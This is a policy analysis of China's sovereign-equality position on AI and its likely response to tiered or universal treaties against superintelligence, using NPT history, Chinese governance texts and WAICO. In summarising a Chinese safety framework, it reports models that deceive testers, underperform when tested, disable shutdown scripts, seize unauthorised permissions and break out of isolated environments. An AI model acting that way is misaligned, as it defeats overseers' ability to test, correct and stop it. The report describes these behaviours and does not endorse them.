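# China's sovereign-equality position on AI and its likely response to tiered or universal restrictions

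## Sovereign equality and the two kinds of AI restriction

China's government holds that every country has an equal right to develop artificial intelligence, that the United Nations should be the main forum for its rules, and that technology blockades are illegitimate. These claims rest on sovereign equality, the rule that states are equal in law whatever their size or power. The position matters for proposed treaties to restrict the most advanced AI, which have so far been debated mostly outside governments. Some proposals would let a few states build it and forbid it to the rest. Others would forbid every state from building superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It is unclear whether Beijing would see the first kind of treaty as containment, meaning the use of AI rules to keep China behind, and whether it would prefer a ban that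 also stopped the United States. No government has proposed either treaty to Beijing, so any answer has to rest on how China has behaved in comparable cases.

Since September 2026, the US government has called AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), for example, uses "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" to mean the hardware behind today's models. A ban on superintelligence in the narrower sense would not necessarily affect those models.

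### What the Charter rule covers

Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". The Charter does not define the principle, but other articles give it some content. Members must fulfil in good faith the obligations they have accepted (Article 2(2)). The UN may not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Security Council takes enforcement action (Article 2(7)). Each member has one vote in the General Assembly (Article 18). None of these provisions entitles a state to any particular technology or requires every treaty to impose the same terms on all states.

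In arguments about AI, "sovereign equality" can mean at least three things. The first is equal legal standing, which means that each state takes part in making the rules and a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The second is equal duties, which means that the rules forbid the same things to every state. The third and most demanding is an equal right to develop, which means that every state may build AI and no other state may legitimately obstruct it. China's version combines an equal voice in rule-making with an equal right to develop.

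A treaty can satisfy one of these and fail another. If a hundred governments freely sign an agreement that burdens them more heavily than it burdens five others, they keep their legal standing but take on unequal duties. A universal prohibition equalises duties, but it does so by reducing every state's right to develop by the same amount. An objection "on grounds of sovereign equality" therefore doesn't by itself identify which of these a treaty fails.

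China's place in the UN complicates its appeal to equality. It is one of five permanent members of the Security Council under Article 23 of the Charter (which still lists the "Republic of China", whose seat the People's Republic took over in 1971). Article 27 gives each of the five a veto by requiring their "concurring votes" for any decision that isn't procedural. All UN members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, which can include economic sanctions under Article 41. China can therefore block sanctions it opposes, while Brazil may have to apply them despite its objections. The veto also matters for arms control, because Article 26 makes the Council responsible for plans to regulate armaments. If an AI treaty relied on the Council for enforcement, China and the United States could each veto any penalty against itself.

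A government can keep an inherited privilege and still sincerely oppose new ones. But Beijing evidently tolerates unequal rules in some settings, which a reader who took its AI statements at face value would miss.

### Tiers: the nuclear model

A tiered treaty gives different states different rights. The standard example, and an obvious precedent for advocates of a tiered AI regime, is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT). Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that test: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which first tested a bomb in 1964. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested weapons since, but none of them can become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty as it stands. Changing the date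 would require an amendment, which all five nuclear-weapon states would have to approve under Article VIII.

The two groups have different obligations. Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire them. They may keep their own weapons. Article II bars the other parties from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons. Article III requires these other parties to accept safeguards, meaning verification by the International Atomic Energy Agency, on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept safeguards on their own nuclear activities, but no party may supply fissionable material to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover it.

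The lower tier gets two things in return for abstaining. Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI obliges every party, including the nuclear-weapon states, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

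The duty to abstain takes effect at once and inspectors can check compliance, whereas the duty to disarm only requires negotiation, with no deadline. The non-nuclear states had one source of leverage, since Article X provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should last. In 1995 that conference extended it indefinitely. A dissatisfied party can still withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

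Of the three meanings of sovereign equality, the NPT preserves equal legal standing, since no state had to join, but abandons equal duties. It preserves the right to develop nuclear technology only in part, because it opens peaceful uses to all states but allows only five to have weapons. China denounced this arrangement in the 1960s but joined the treaty in 1992 as one of the five nuclear-weapon states.

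A tiered AI treaty built on this pattern would need a line between the tiers, inspections for the states below it, and some offer of peaceful AI in exchange for abstention. It would also need a counterpart to Article I, which would be awkward for China even in the upper tier. Chinese companies publish many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A promise not to transfer advanced AI "to any recipient whatsoever" would end that practice for the models the treaty covered.

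### A ban on everyone

An equal ban, or universal prohibition, forbids the same activity to every state, including the most advanced. It needs no list of privileged countries and no cut-off date, so its text does not have to rank China. Governments below the frontier can also answer the charge of hypocrisy more simply, because the leading states have given up what they ask others to forgo.

A rule that applies equally to every country can still affect them unequally. A ban on superintelligence would constrain whoever was closest to building it the most, which on present evidence means American companies. That would appeal to a country in second place, because the ban removes the danger that its rival gets there first and makes its lead permanent. But American firms would keep their advantage in the AI that the ban didn't cover, and US chip controls would continue unless the treaty lifted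 them. If Beijing feared being held in second place, it could be suspicious of a universal ban too, especially if the inspectors took their instructions from Washington.

### China's standing at the end of 2026

China has the strongest open-weight models in the world and trails the leading American models by some months, though estimates of the gap vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight model by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December the open-weight leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare only public models,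 and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The gap nearly closes on another scale, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points when it appeared in October, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That put it two points above Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. An earlier Chinese model did less well with CAISI, the US government's testing centre; NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, based on tests in April 2026, placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models since 2023 had trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

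The gap also varies by ability. In July, British and American government institutes tested an older Kimi model, Kimi K3, for skill at cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it below the leading US systems. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight system for cyber tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which performed at a level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

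A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party nevertheless argued that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. It cited a Chinese open-weight model that could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American system that had been judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months. The report's stronger point is that anyone can download such a model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

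China's weak point in AI is its supply of chips. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese firms get roughly 30 per cent of their AI computing power from data centres abroad, a route that US rules have restricted since 19 November. Nvidia has stopped shipping its H200 processors to China, and Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, has held up a consignment of about 600,000 H200s. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is running at 98 per cent of capacity. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China anyway. Supply is still so tight that Tencent has warned its next generation of models may take longer.

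Chinese state media have reported both that China's AI gap with the US is narrowing and that it could widen. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the Global Times, cited an American report that the gap could widen through 2027.

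This makes it hard to say which tier China would occupy. The NPT had a convenient test, which was whether a state had exploded a nuclear device by the end of 1966. AI has no comparable event. A treaty could copy the formula and recognise as an "advanced AI state" any country whose companies had released a model scoring at least 337 on Raschka's index by a given date. An American model reached that score at the start of September 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro became available on 23 October. If Kimi was the first Chinese model to reach it, a cut-off of 1 October would recognise only the United States, while a cut-off of 1 November would recognise both countries. Raising the threshold to 368 would exclude China again. China would probably fare worse under a test based on access to advanced chips than under one based on the quality of its models. Its political status would therefore depend on small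 technical choices, and Beijing would have good reason to ask who was making them.

### Three explanations of Chinese conduct

Beijing's support for equality has three possible explanations, which lead to different expectations about how it will respond to restrictions. The explanation from principle is that Beijing opposes unequal rules as such, whoever gains from them. The explanation from position, which is more cynical, is that it objects only to tiers that leave it out. The explanation from need is that it cares less about rank than about what a rule restricts, and accepts equal bans on things it can do without.

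| Explanation | Tiered treaty, China in the upper tier | Tiered treaty, China in the lower tier | Equal ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Refuses | Refuses | Has no objection on grounds of equality |
| Position | Accepts | Refuses as containment | Has no objection to its rank; asks whether the ban locks in an American lead |
| Need | Accepts if it keeps the systems it relies on | Refuses, unless it can spare what the treaty forbids | Accepts only if it thinks it can do without superintelligence |

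The row for principle leaves unclear whether sovereign equality means equal duties or an equal right to develop. An equal ban fully satisfies a principle of equal duties. But if the principle is an equal right to develop, even a ban that treats states alike takes something from all of them, and Beijing could object on behalf of developing countries that have barely begun to benefit from AI. Its response would then depend largely on whether it regarded superintelligence as part of development or as something separate and dangerous.

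The lower-tier column does little to distinguish the explanations, because almost any government would resist a treaty that placed it there. For example, Chinese hostility to American chip controls fits all three. Two kinds of cases are more informative. In the first, China could have had a privileged place, so principle and position predict opposite responses. The second is equal bans on weapons that China valued, which a state moved by principle should sign and one moved by need should not. The explanations can also be true together, with principle shaping what Chinese diplomats say and need determining what they sign.

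## China's official AI governance documents, 2023 to 2026

Since October 2023, China has set out its terms for AI rules in a series of short public texts, most of them a page or two long, and recently in the founding agreement of an international organisation. Only that agreement is a treaty. The others are non-binding policy statements, but Chinese negotiators would start from them. They repeat so much wording that changes from one to the next are easy to spot.

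### The 2023 initiative: tiers for systems, not for countries

President Xi Jinping put forward the first of these documents, the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2023. It says that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", have the same right to develop and use AI. Near the end, it makes a broader call for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries". Taken literally, "equal rules" means equal duties, so a ban on superintelligence that applied to every country would meet this demand, but a treaty that let five states build what it forbade to everyone else would not.

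In the initiative, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to keep other countries from developing AI. It also opposes using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to set up barriers and disrupt supply chains. In Chinese diplomatic usage, "unilateral coercive measures" means sanctions and export controls, especially American ones.

Yet the same text endorses tiers that rank AI systems by how dangerous they are, whoever builds them. China asks for a testing system "based on AI risk levels" and for "tiered and category-based management". Suppose a treaty put translation software in a bottom class, models that can help with cyberattacks in a middle class with compulsory testing, and systems able to design their own successors in a top class that nobody may build. A company in Shenzhen would face the same rules as one in San Francisco, and the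 scheme would fit the initiative's wording. If the treaty then let a list of approved states build top-class systems, it would create the kind of barrier between countries that China rejects. The 2023 wording would therefore allow a ban on the most dangerous systems that applied equally to every country, although China did not propose one. It does not support a treaty that divides states into two classes, as the nuclear model does. In practice, ranking systems by risk can also affect countries unequally, since a threshold based on computing power would work against a country that is short of chips.

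Two other passages in the initiative are relevant to a treaty. The first urges "all countries, especially major countries" to be prudent with military AI. This is the only place where the initiative asks more of powerful states than of weaker ones, and China considers itself a major country. The second calls on governments to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. Beijing therefore accepts that some users should be denied AI for some purposes, but it objects to restricting states in the same way.

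China supports talks "within the United Nations framework" to create an international body that would govern AI. The initiative does not specify what powers the body would have.

### From the General Assembly to Shanghai

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal on helping countries build AI capacity. According to the Chinese UN mission's summary, quoted in *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, University of Lodz, 2026), the resolution encourages practical help for developing countries, a stronger voice for them in AI governance, and an "open, fair, and non-discriminatory business environment". That last phrase is the closest the summary comes to the complaint about barriers, and the summary contains no criticism of exclusive groups or coercive measures. A resolution that needed consensus, including from the United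 States, was unlikely to include such criticism. Assembly resolutions of this kind are also only recommendations.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi was blunter that September. In a speech on the same subject, he argued that the world has "only one system and one set of rules", centred on the UN, and that governments should build the AI mechanism inside it. In December, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that China opposed both "small circles" aimed at particular nations and rules that a few countries impose on others. The quotations from both speeches are the Lodz researchers' translations.

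In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI. The same month, China published a *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, in which it renewed its call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". The plan includes both a shared approach to safety and access to the technology, but does not specify what anyone would have to give up for the shared approach.

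The 2023 initiative does not use the phrase "sovereign equality". In September 2025, at the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu listed it first among five principles (Ma, 2025). The others were the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and "real actions". Under Ma's first principle, every country has a right to AI development and may take part in decisions "on an equal footing", and AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". All five principles come from the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced shortly before for world politics in general. Ma was applying an existing doctrine to AI, so his wording may not reflect a considered view on how to regulate advanced models.

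Ma's second principle added another complaint that isn't in the 2023 initiative. He said states should "resist the overstretching of the national security concept" and keep AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony". The target is the American practice of justifying chip controls on security grounds. His third principle made the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. Ma described China as both a champion of equal footing and a "permanent member of the U.N. Security Council", a status only five states hold.

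Two days earlier China had launched its *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), which the Foreign Ministry also published. Its five "campaigns", for public services, science, industry, culture and training, all concern spreading the use of AI. It includes a good deal about telemedicine but nothing about what a developing country might have to forgo.

Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), is the most authoritative statement so far. He called on countries to resist stretching the idea of national security when they make AI policy, and to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others". He said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned against "new historical injustice in AI". But he did not repeat the explicit claims of 2023 and 2025. He asked for "just and equitable"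 governance, without using the words "sovereign equality", "equal rights" or "equal rules". He also recognised the UN's "important role", a milder description than that of his deputy minister, Ma, who had called it the main channel.

The adjective alone is weak evidence. A head of state opening a conference speaks more loosely than a diplomat at the UN, and the WAICO agreement, signed the day before the speech, commits its members to the UN Charter's purposes. But by July 2026 China had its own organisation to promote, which it did not have when Wang insisted on a single system.

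### The growing language on loss of control

While the equality claims stayed much the same, Chinese officials became more specific about an old worry, that people might lose control of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to superintelligence, collects the main statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The October 2023 initiative asked that AI always remain under human control. At Davos in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries" and offered to discuss "robust rules" under the UN.

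Xi's 2026 speech carried this language to the top of the Chinese state. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "is always under human control", and closed by asking countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". (He kept the horse, too, but now it was a "fine steed" that should gallop with both speed and stability.)

MIRI reasonably quotes both passages as evidence that China wants to coordinate, but it omits the sentence immediately after the first, in which Xi discusses the overstretching of national security. Taken together, the two sentences treat losing control of AI as a danger to everybody that justifies common measures, and treat restrictions that protect one country from another as illegitimate. Anyone drafting a treaty would need to respect this distinction. If American officials defended an AI agreement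 as a way to stay ahead of China, they would be presenting it as the kind of restriction Xi considers illegitimate.

Most of the technical detail comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body. It has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024, and has been more worried each time. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in the second edition about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared on 14 September 2026. TC260 drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Xinhua's report on the release, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), describes the series as a way to carry out the 2023 initiative. The framework also addresses the "questions of our times"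 that Xi raised in Shanghai two months earlier, so the diplomatic and technical texts are parts of one policy.

In the preface, TC260 says AI already shows a self-accelerating trend in which models improve themselves recursively, and warns that the speed and direction of progress "may exceed human anticipation and control" (English version). Many researchers expect superintelligence to arrive through recursive self-improvement, where each generation of AI helps to build a better one. The framework also says models may depart from their makers' intentions by acquiring system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving testers, hiding their real abilities or refusing instructions. A boxed passage cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and models that broke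 out of an isolated environment into real external systems to improve their scores.

Preventing loss of control is one of the five principles in TC260's framework. TC260 also calls for research into consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and for prompt measures against dangers to human survival and development. The framework comes closer than any other official Chinese text to the concerns behind a ban on superintelligence.

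There are reasons not to read more into the framework than that. It is guidance from a committee, although China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) presented it as issued by the Chinese government. Its opening principles make promoting AI innovation the first priority and safety a condition for it. Under supply-chain security, TC260 also lists the danger that "individual countries" will use technological monopoly and export controls to cut off chips and software, so American chip policy appears in the same list of risks as deceptive models. Other official experts are less worried. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report that artificial general intelligence could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

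Open-weight models put China's goal of wide access to AI in direct conflict with its safety concerns. In the 2023 initiative, Beijing wants AI available to the public "under open-source terms". TC260 now warns that users can remove or bypass the safeguards on open-weight models and that developers cannot repair every copy after release. (It also complains that outsiders can hardly check the safety rules of closed models.) A strict rule against spreading dangerous models would address the safety concerns about open-weight models at the expense of public access.

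### China's terms, and what is missing from them

Taken together, the texts amount to a fairly stable set of conditions for international AI rules:

1. Every country has an equal right to develop and use AI.
2. The same rules apply to all countries, and developing countries get a larger say in making them.
3. The UN is the main channel, and decisions rest on broad consensus.
4. No group of states shuts others out, whether by ideology or through export controls and other coercive measures.
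5. No state stretches the idea of national security to justify restrictions, or puts its own security above that of others.
6. Controls follow the level of risk of an AI system, and people keep control of it.
7. Countries with advanced AI share it, through open-source release, training and technical help.
8. International rules respect differences in national policy and practice.

The third and eighth conditions would make any strict treaty difficult, even one that bound every country equally. If a rule needs consensus, any government can block it. Respect for national differences is easy to grant on privacy law or content standards, but an agreement on dangerous AI would need inspectors in data centres, and a government could cite the same principle to keep them out. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło found that Chinese speeches at the UN offer little on how countries would implement or enforce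 the norms they promote.

The 2023 initiative, Ma's principles and Xi's speech do not propose banning any class of civilian AI, capping computing power or limiting China's own frontier models. None of the three mentions superintelligence. The closest the 2023 initiative comes to restraint is its call for prudence in military AI, which sets no threshold for a violation. TC260's five principles extend to research into norms for catastrophic risk, but they also set no limit on capability.

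This silence is consistent with more than one explanation of Chinese conduct. A government that needs AI for growth would avoid naming a limit it might later have to observe. But a government sincerely committed to equal rules could also wait for others to join before restricting itself. These texts were also written for audiences that want more AI. The texts do show that an equal ban would be a new idea for Beijing. An advocate could cite the second and sixth conditions in support of a ban, and a Chinese official could cite the first and seventh against it.

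### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has put its terms into institutional form through WAICO. In June 2026, Wang Yi said that all parties were welcome to join, according to Zhao's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent, Shanghai-based intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

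The membership is drawn almost entirely from the developing world and the former Soviet Union. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the first 37 members:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (with Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
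| North, West and Central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Togo |
| East and southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam and Georgia, six of the eight later members, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

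WAICO's first 37 members don't include the United States, Britain, Japan or any member of the European Union. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are also absent, though they belong with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies. Thailand's leader came to the Shanghai conference, but Thailand isn't on the list either. George Chen, a consultant interviewed for *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement on AI supply chains. None of the six Pax Silica signatories that Ng and Chan name (Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India) is among WAICO's first 37 members.

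WAICO is not formally an exclusive group of the kind China condemns, since any state may join, but it fits poorly with Wang's "one system". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Chinese officials present it as supporting the UN, and Ma had expected WAICO and the UN dialogue to reinforce each other. Both descriptions can be true as long as WAICO's work is training and technical help. If it began to write rules, China would be running a second channel alongside the UN, which it calls the main channel. TC260's principle on international cooperation already moves a little in that direction, since it names WAICO as an authoritative platform and doesn't mention the UN.

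The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council may also admit observers and set up working groups. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report on the organisation's plans, lists three tasks: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role. Members are to observe sovereign equality.

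The voting rule would be a good test of what that means, since China designed WAICO and could have given itself a privileged place in it. Xinhua reports that the agreement covers decision-making procedures but doesn't describe them, and SESEC's summary of the Council gives no voting rule.

WAICO is a poor candidate for policing advanced AI. The same Xinhua report describes it as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says joining won't place "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on any country's AI development or affect its dealings with third parties. The word "unnecessary" leaves a little room for constraints that members later decide are necessary. But a WAICO prohibition would not bind the United States, and China would have no reason to accept one while American firms continued the prohibited work.

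The organisation has also barely begun. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's roundup of that day's votes, *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun noted that China was the first to ratify it. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports his promise that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, meaning the developing countries Beijing claims to speak for.

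### Is the equality language only diplomacy?

Given that emphasis, one might suspect that China invokes sovereign equality to win friends. The best systematic evidence on how China uses the language is the Lodz study, for which Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło collected 794 speeches from the website of China's UN mission, all given in Chinese by Chinese diplomats in 2024 and 2025. They labeled passages with seven themes, including development, governance, security, AI, and "hegemony and the West", and counted how often AI appeared in the same passage as each of the others.

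Chinese diplomats at the UN talk about AI mostly as something poor countries should have more of, and seldom use it to attack Washington openly. AI was a minor theme, appearing in 322 of 8,451 coded passages (3.8 per cent). Of the 412 pairings between AI and another theme, 165 (40 per cent) were with development, 121 (29.4 per cent) with governance, 54 with security, 36 with society and 29 with the economy. Only 7 (1.7 per cent) were with hegemony and the West, or 8 with references to the United States included.

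The researchers conclude that the main feature of this discourse is "the deliberate use of normative ambiguity". Beijing leaves terms such as fairness and inclusiveness undefined, so they attract a wide coalition and commit China to very little. The speeches also avoid discussing surveillance, data governance and enforcement. The researchers suggest that China may favour the UN partly because its one-state-one-vote structure gives developing countries more weight.

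The counts don't prove the claim about intent. None of the seven themes is equality or sovereignty, so the figures don't measure how important those words are. A low score for hegemony doesn't mean that the grievance is weak, because a diplomat can object to chip controls as an obstacle to development without naming a culprit. Vague wording is also the usual result when nearly 200 governments try to agree. But the paper's reading of the speeches is persuasive on one point, that Beijing has kept its promises general enough to escape from most of them.

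China's offers of practical help also support reading its language on equality as diplomacy aimed at the Global South. In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional and political groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Chen took the speech as a signal that the developing world could rely on China. The Lodz researchers point out that the recipients are future markets for Chinese technology. On this view, Beijing promotes equality to win over developing countries and would drop it if Washington offered China a place in the upper tier.

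However, repeating a commitment in public for three years makes it harder for a government to abandon, whatever its original motive. China has told these countries that AI governance must not belong to the wealthy, and has founded an organisation with them on the basis of sovereign equality. If it then signed a treaty with the United States that allowed both countries advanced AI but forbade it to Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, it would have to defend the treaty in WAICO's Council. Those governments could withhold support that Beijing values in the General Assembly, and American diplomats could quote Ma's speech against it.

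A tiered ban would strain China's relations with its partners, though probably not enough to make Beijing reject it. Many WAICO members depend on Chinese technology and loans and could do little more than complain. Beijing could also offer them generous access to everything below the forbidden level, as the NPT does with peaceful nuclear energy, and China has already made a larger reversal than this in its position on the NPT itself. An equal ban would be easier for China diplomatically, because it would not have to explain why it kept what its partners gave up. It would only need to argue that the "right to AI development" had never included a right to build superintelligence, a question that its official texts have so far left open.

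## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: denounced in the 1960s, joined in 1992

China opposed nuclear restrictions before the NPT existed. On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but permitted them underground. China had not yet built a bomb, and it had warned Moscow not to promise on China's behalf that it wouldn't, presenting this as a matter of sovereign rights. On 31 July Beijing denounced the treaty as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". Taiwan Today, published by the rival government in Taipei, quoted the phrase and called Beijing's position "haughty and irrational".

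The test ban had no tiers, since all its parties gave up the same kinds of test. But it suited its three sponsors, which had already tested heavily in the open air and could go on refining their weapons underground. A newcomer would find it much harder to start with underground tests. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued with China's first nuclear test the year after the treaty was signed, complained that the treaty "tried to consolidate the nuclear monopoly" of the three powers. Beijing rejected a formally equal rule because it preserved other countries' lead, and it could object to an equal ban on superintelligence on the same ground.

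Beijing was also thinking of its own nuclear programme. In August 1963 Peking Radio called the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot", according to the press report *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. The State Department denied that Washington and Moscow were colluding against China, but confirmed that the United States wanted to stop the spread of atomic arms. In a statement carried in NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*, the Soviet government argued that two or three bombs would solve nothing for China and would exhaust its economy.

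### The counter-proposal and the first bomb

In response to the test ban, Premier Zhou Enlai wrote to the world's heads of government on 2 August, proposing the same ban on nuclear weapons for every country, whether or not it had them. Under the proposal, printed in the official English-language weekly Peking Review (1963), each country would undertake not to use, export, import, manufacture, test or stockpile nuclear weapons. Each would also destroy any it had, along with their means of delivery, and disband its weapons laboratories, test sites and factories.

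Four measures would come first:

1. Close all military bases on foreign soil and bring home any nuclear weapons kept abroad.
2. Set up nuclear-free zones, including one that covered China, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union.
3. Stop all trade in nuclear weapons and in the technical data for making them.
4. End all nuclear tests, including those underground.

If carried out, the plan would have ended China's own weapons programme about fourteen months before its first nuclear test. But the order of the steps suited China, which had no nuclear weapons to destroy, while the United States had a large network of foreign bases to close. Zhou's text also included no inspections, so nobody could have confirmed that the Chinese programme had stopped. Beijing could be fairly confident that Washington would refuse, so the offer is weak evidence that China would have accepted an equal ban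 in practice. It is better evidence that Beijing considered it fair for the strongest states to give things up first.

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. In a statement that day, the Chinese government called self-defence "the inalienable right of every sovereign state" and said American threats had forced it to build the weapon. It promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It also argued that its bomb would bring abolition closer. While only a few states had nuclear weapons, it said, they could threaten everyone else: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." Once the threatened countries were armed too, blackmail would stop working and a complete prohibition would become more likely.

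That did not happen. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and none has accepted a prohibition. But the same reasoning could easily reappear with AI, and a government that reasons this way will try to catch up before it negotiates.

China's proposal also became less demanding once it had a bomb. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes both versions in its own history of the episode, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. In 1963 the first measures included an end to all tests and a nuclear-free zone that covered China. In 1964 Beijing kept the long-term goal of complete prohibition and again asked for a world summit on it, but the first step was now only a promise not to use nuclear weapons. China could have made that promise and kept its bomb and its test programme, both of which the 1963 measures would have ruled out.

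### Refusing a place in the upper tier

The UN General Assembly endorsed the NPT on 12 June 1968. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, responded with a commentary that Peking Review (1968) published in English under the title "A Nuclear Fraud Jointly Hatched by the United States and the Soviet Union". The commentator called the NPT a "thoroughly unequal treaty". In China the phrase "unequal treaty" recalls the agreements that foreign powers forced on the country in the nineteenth century.

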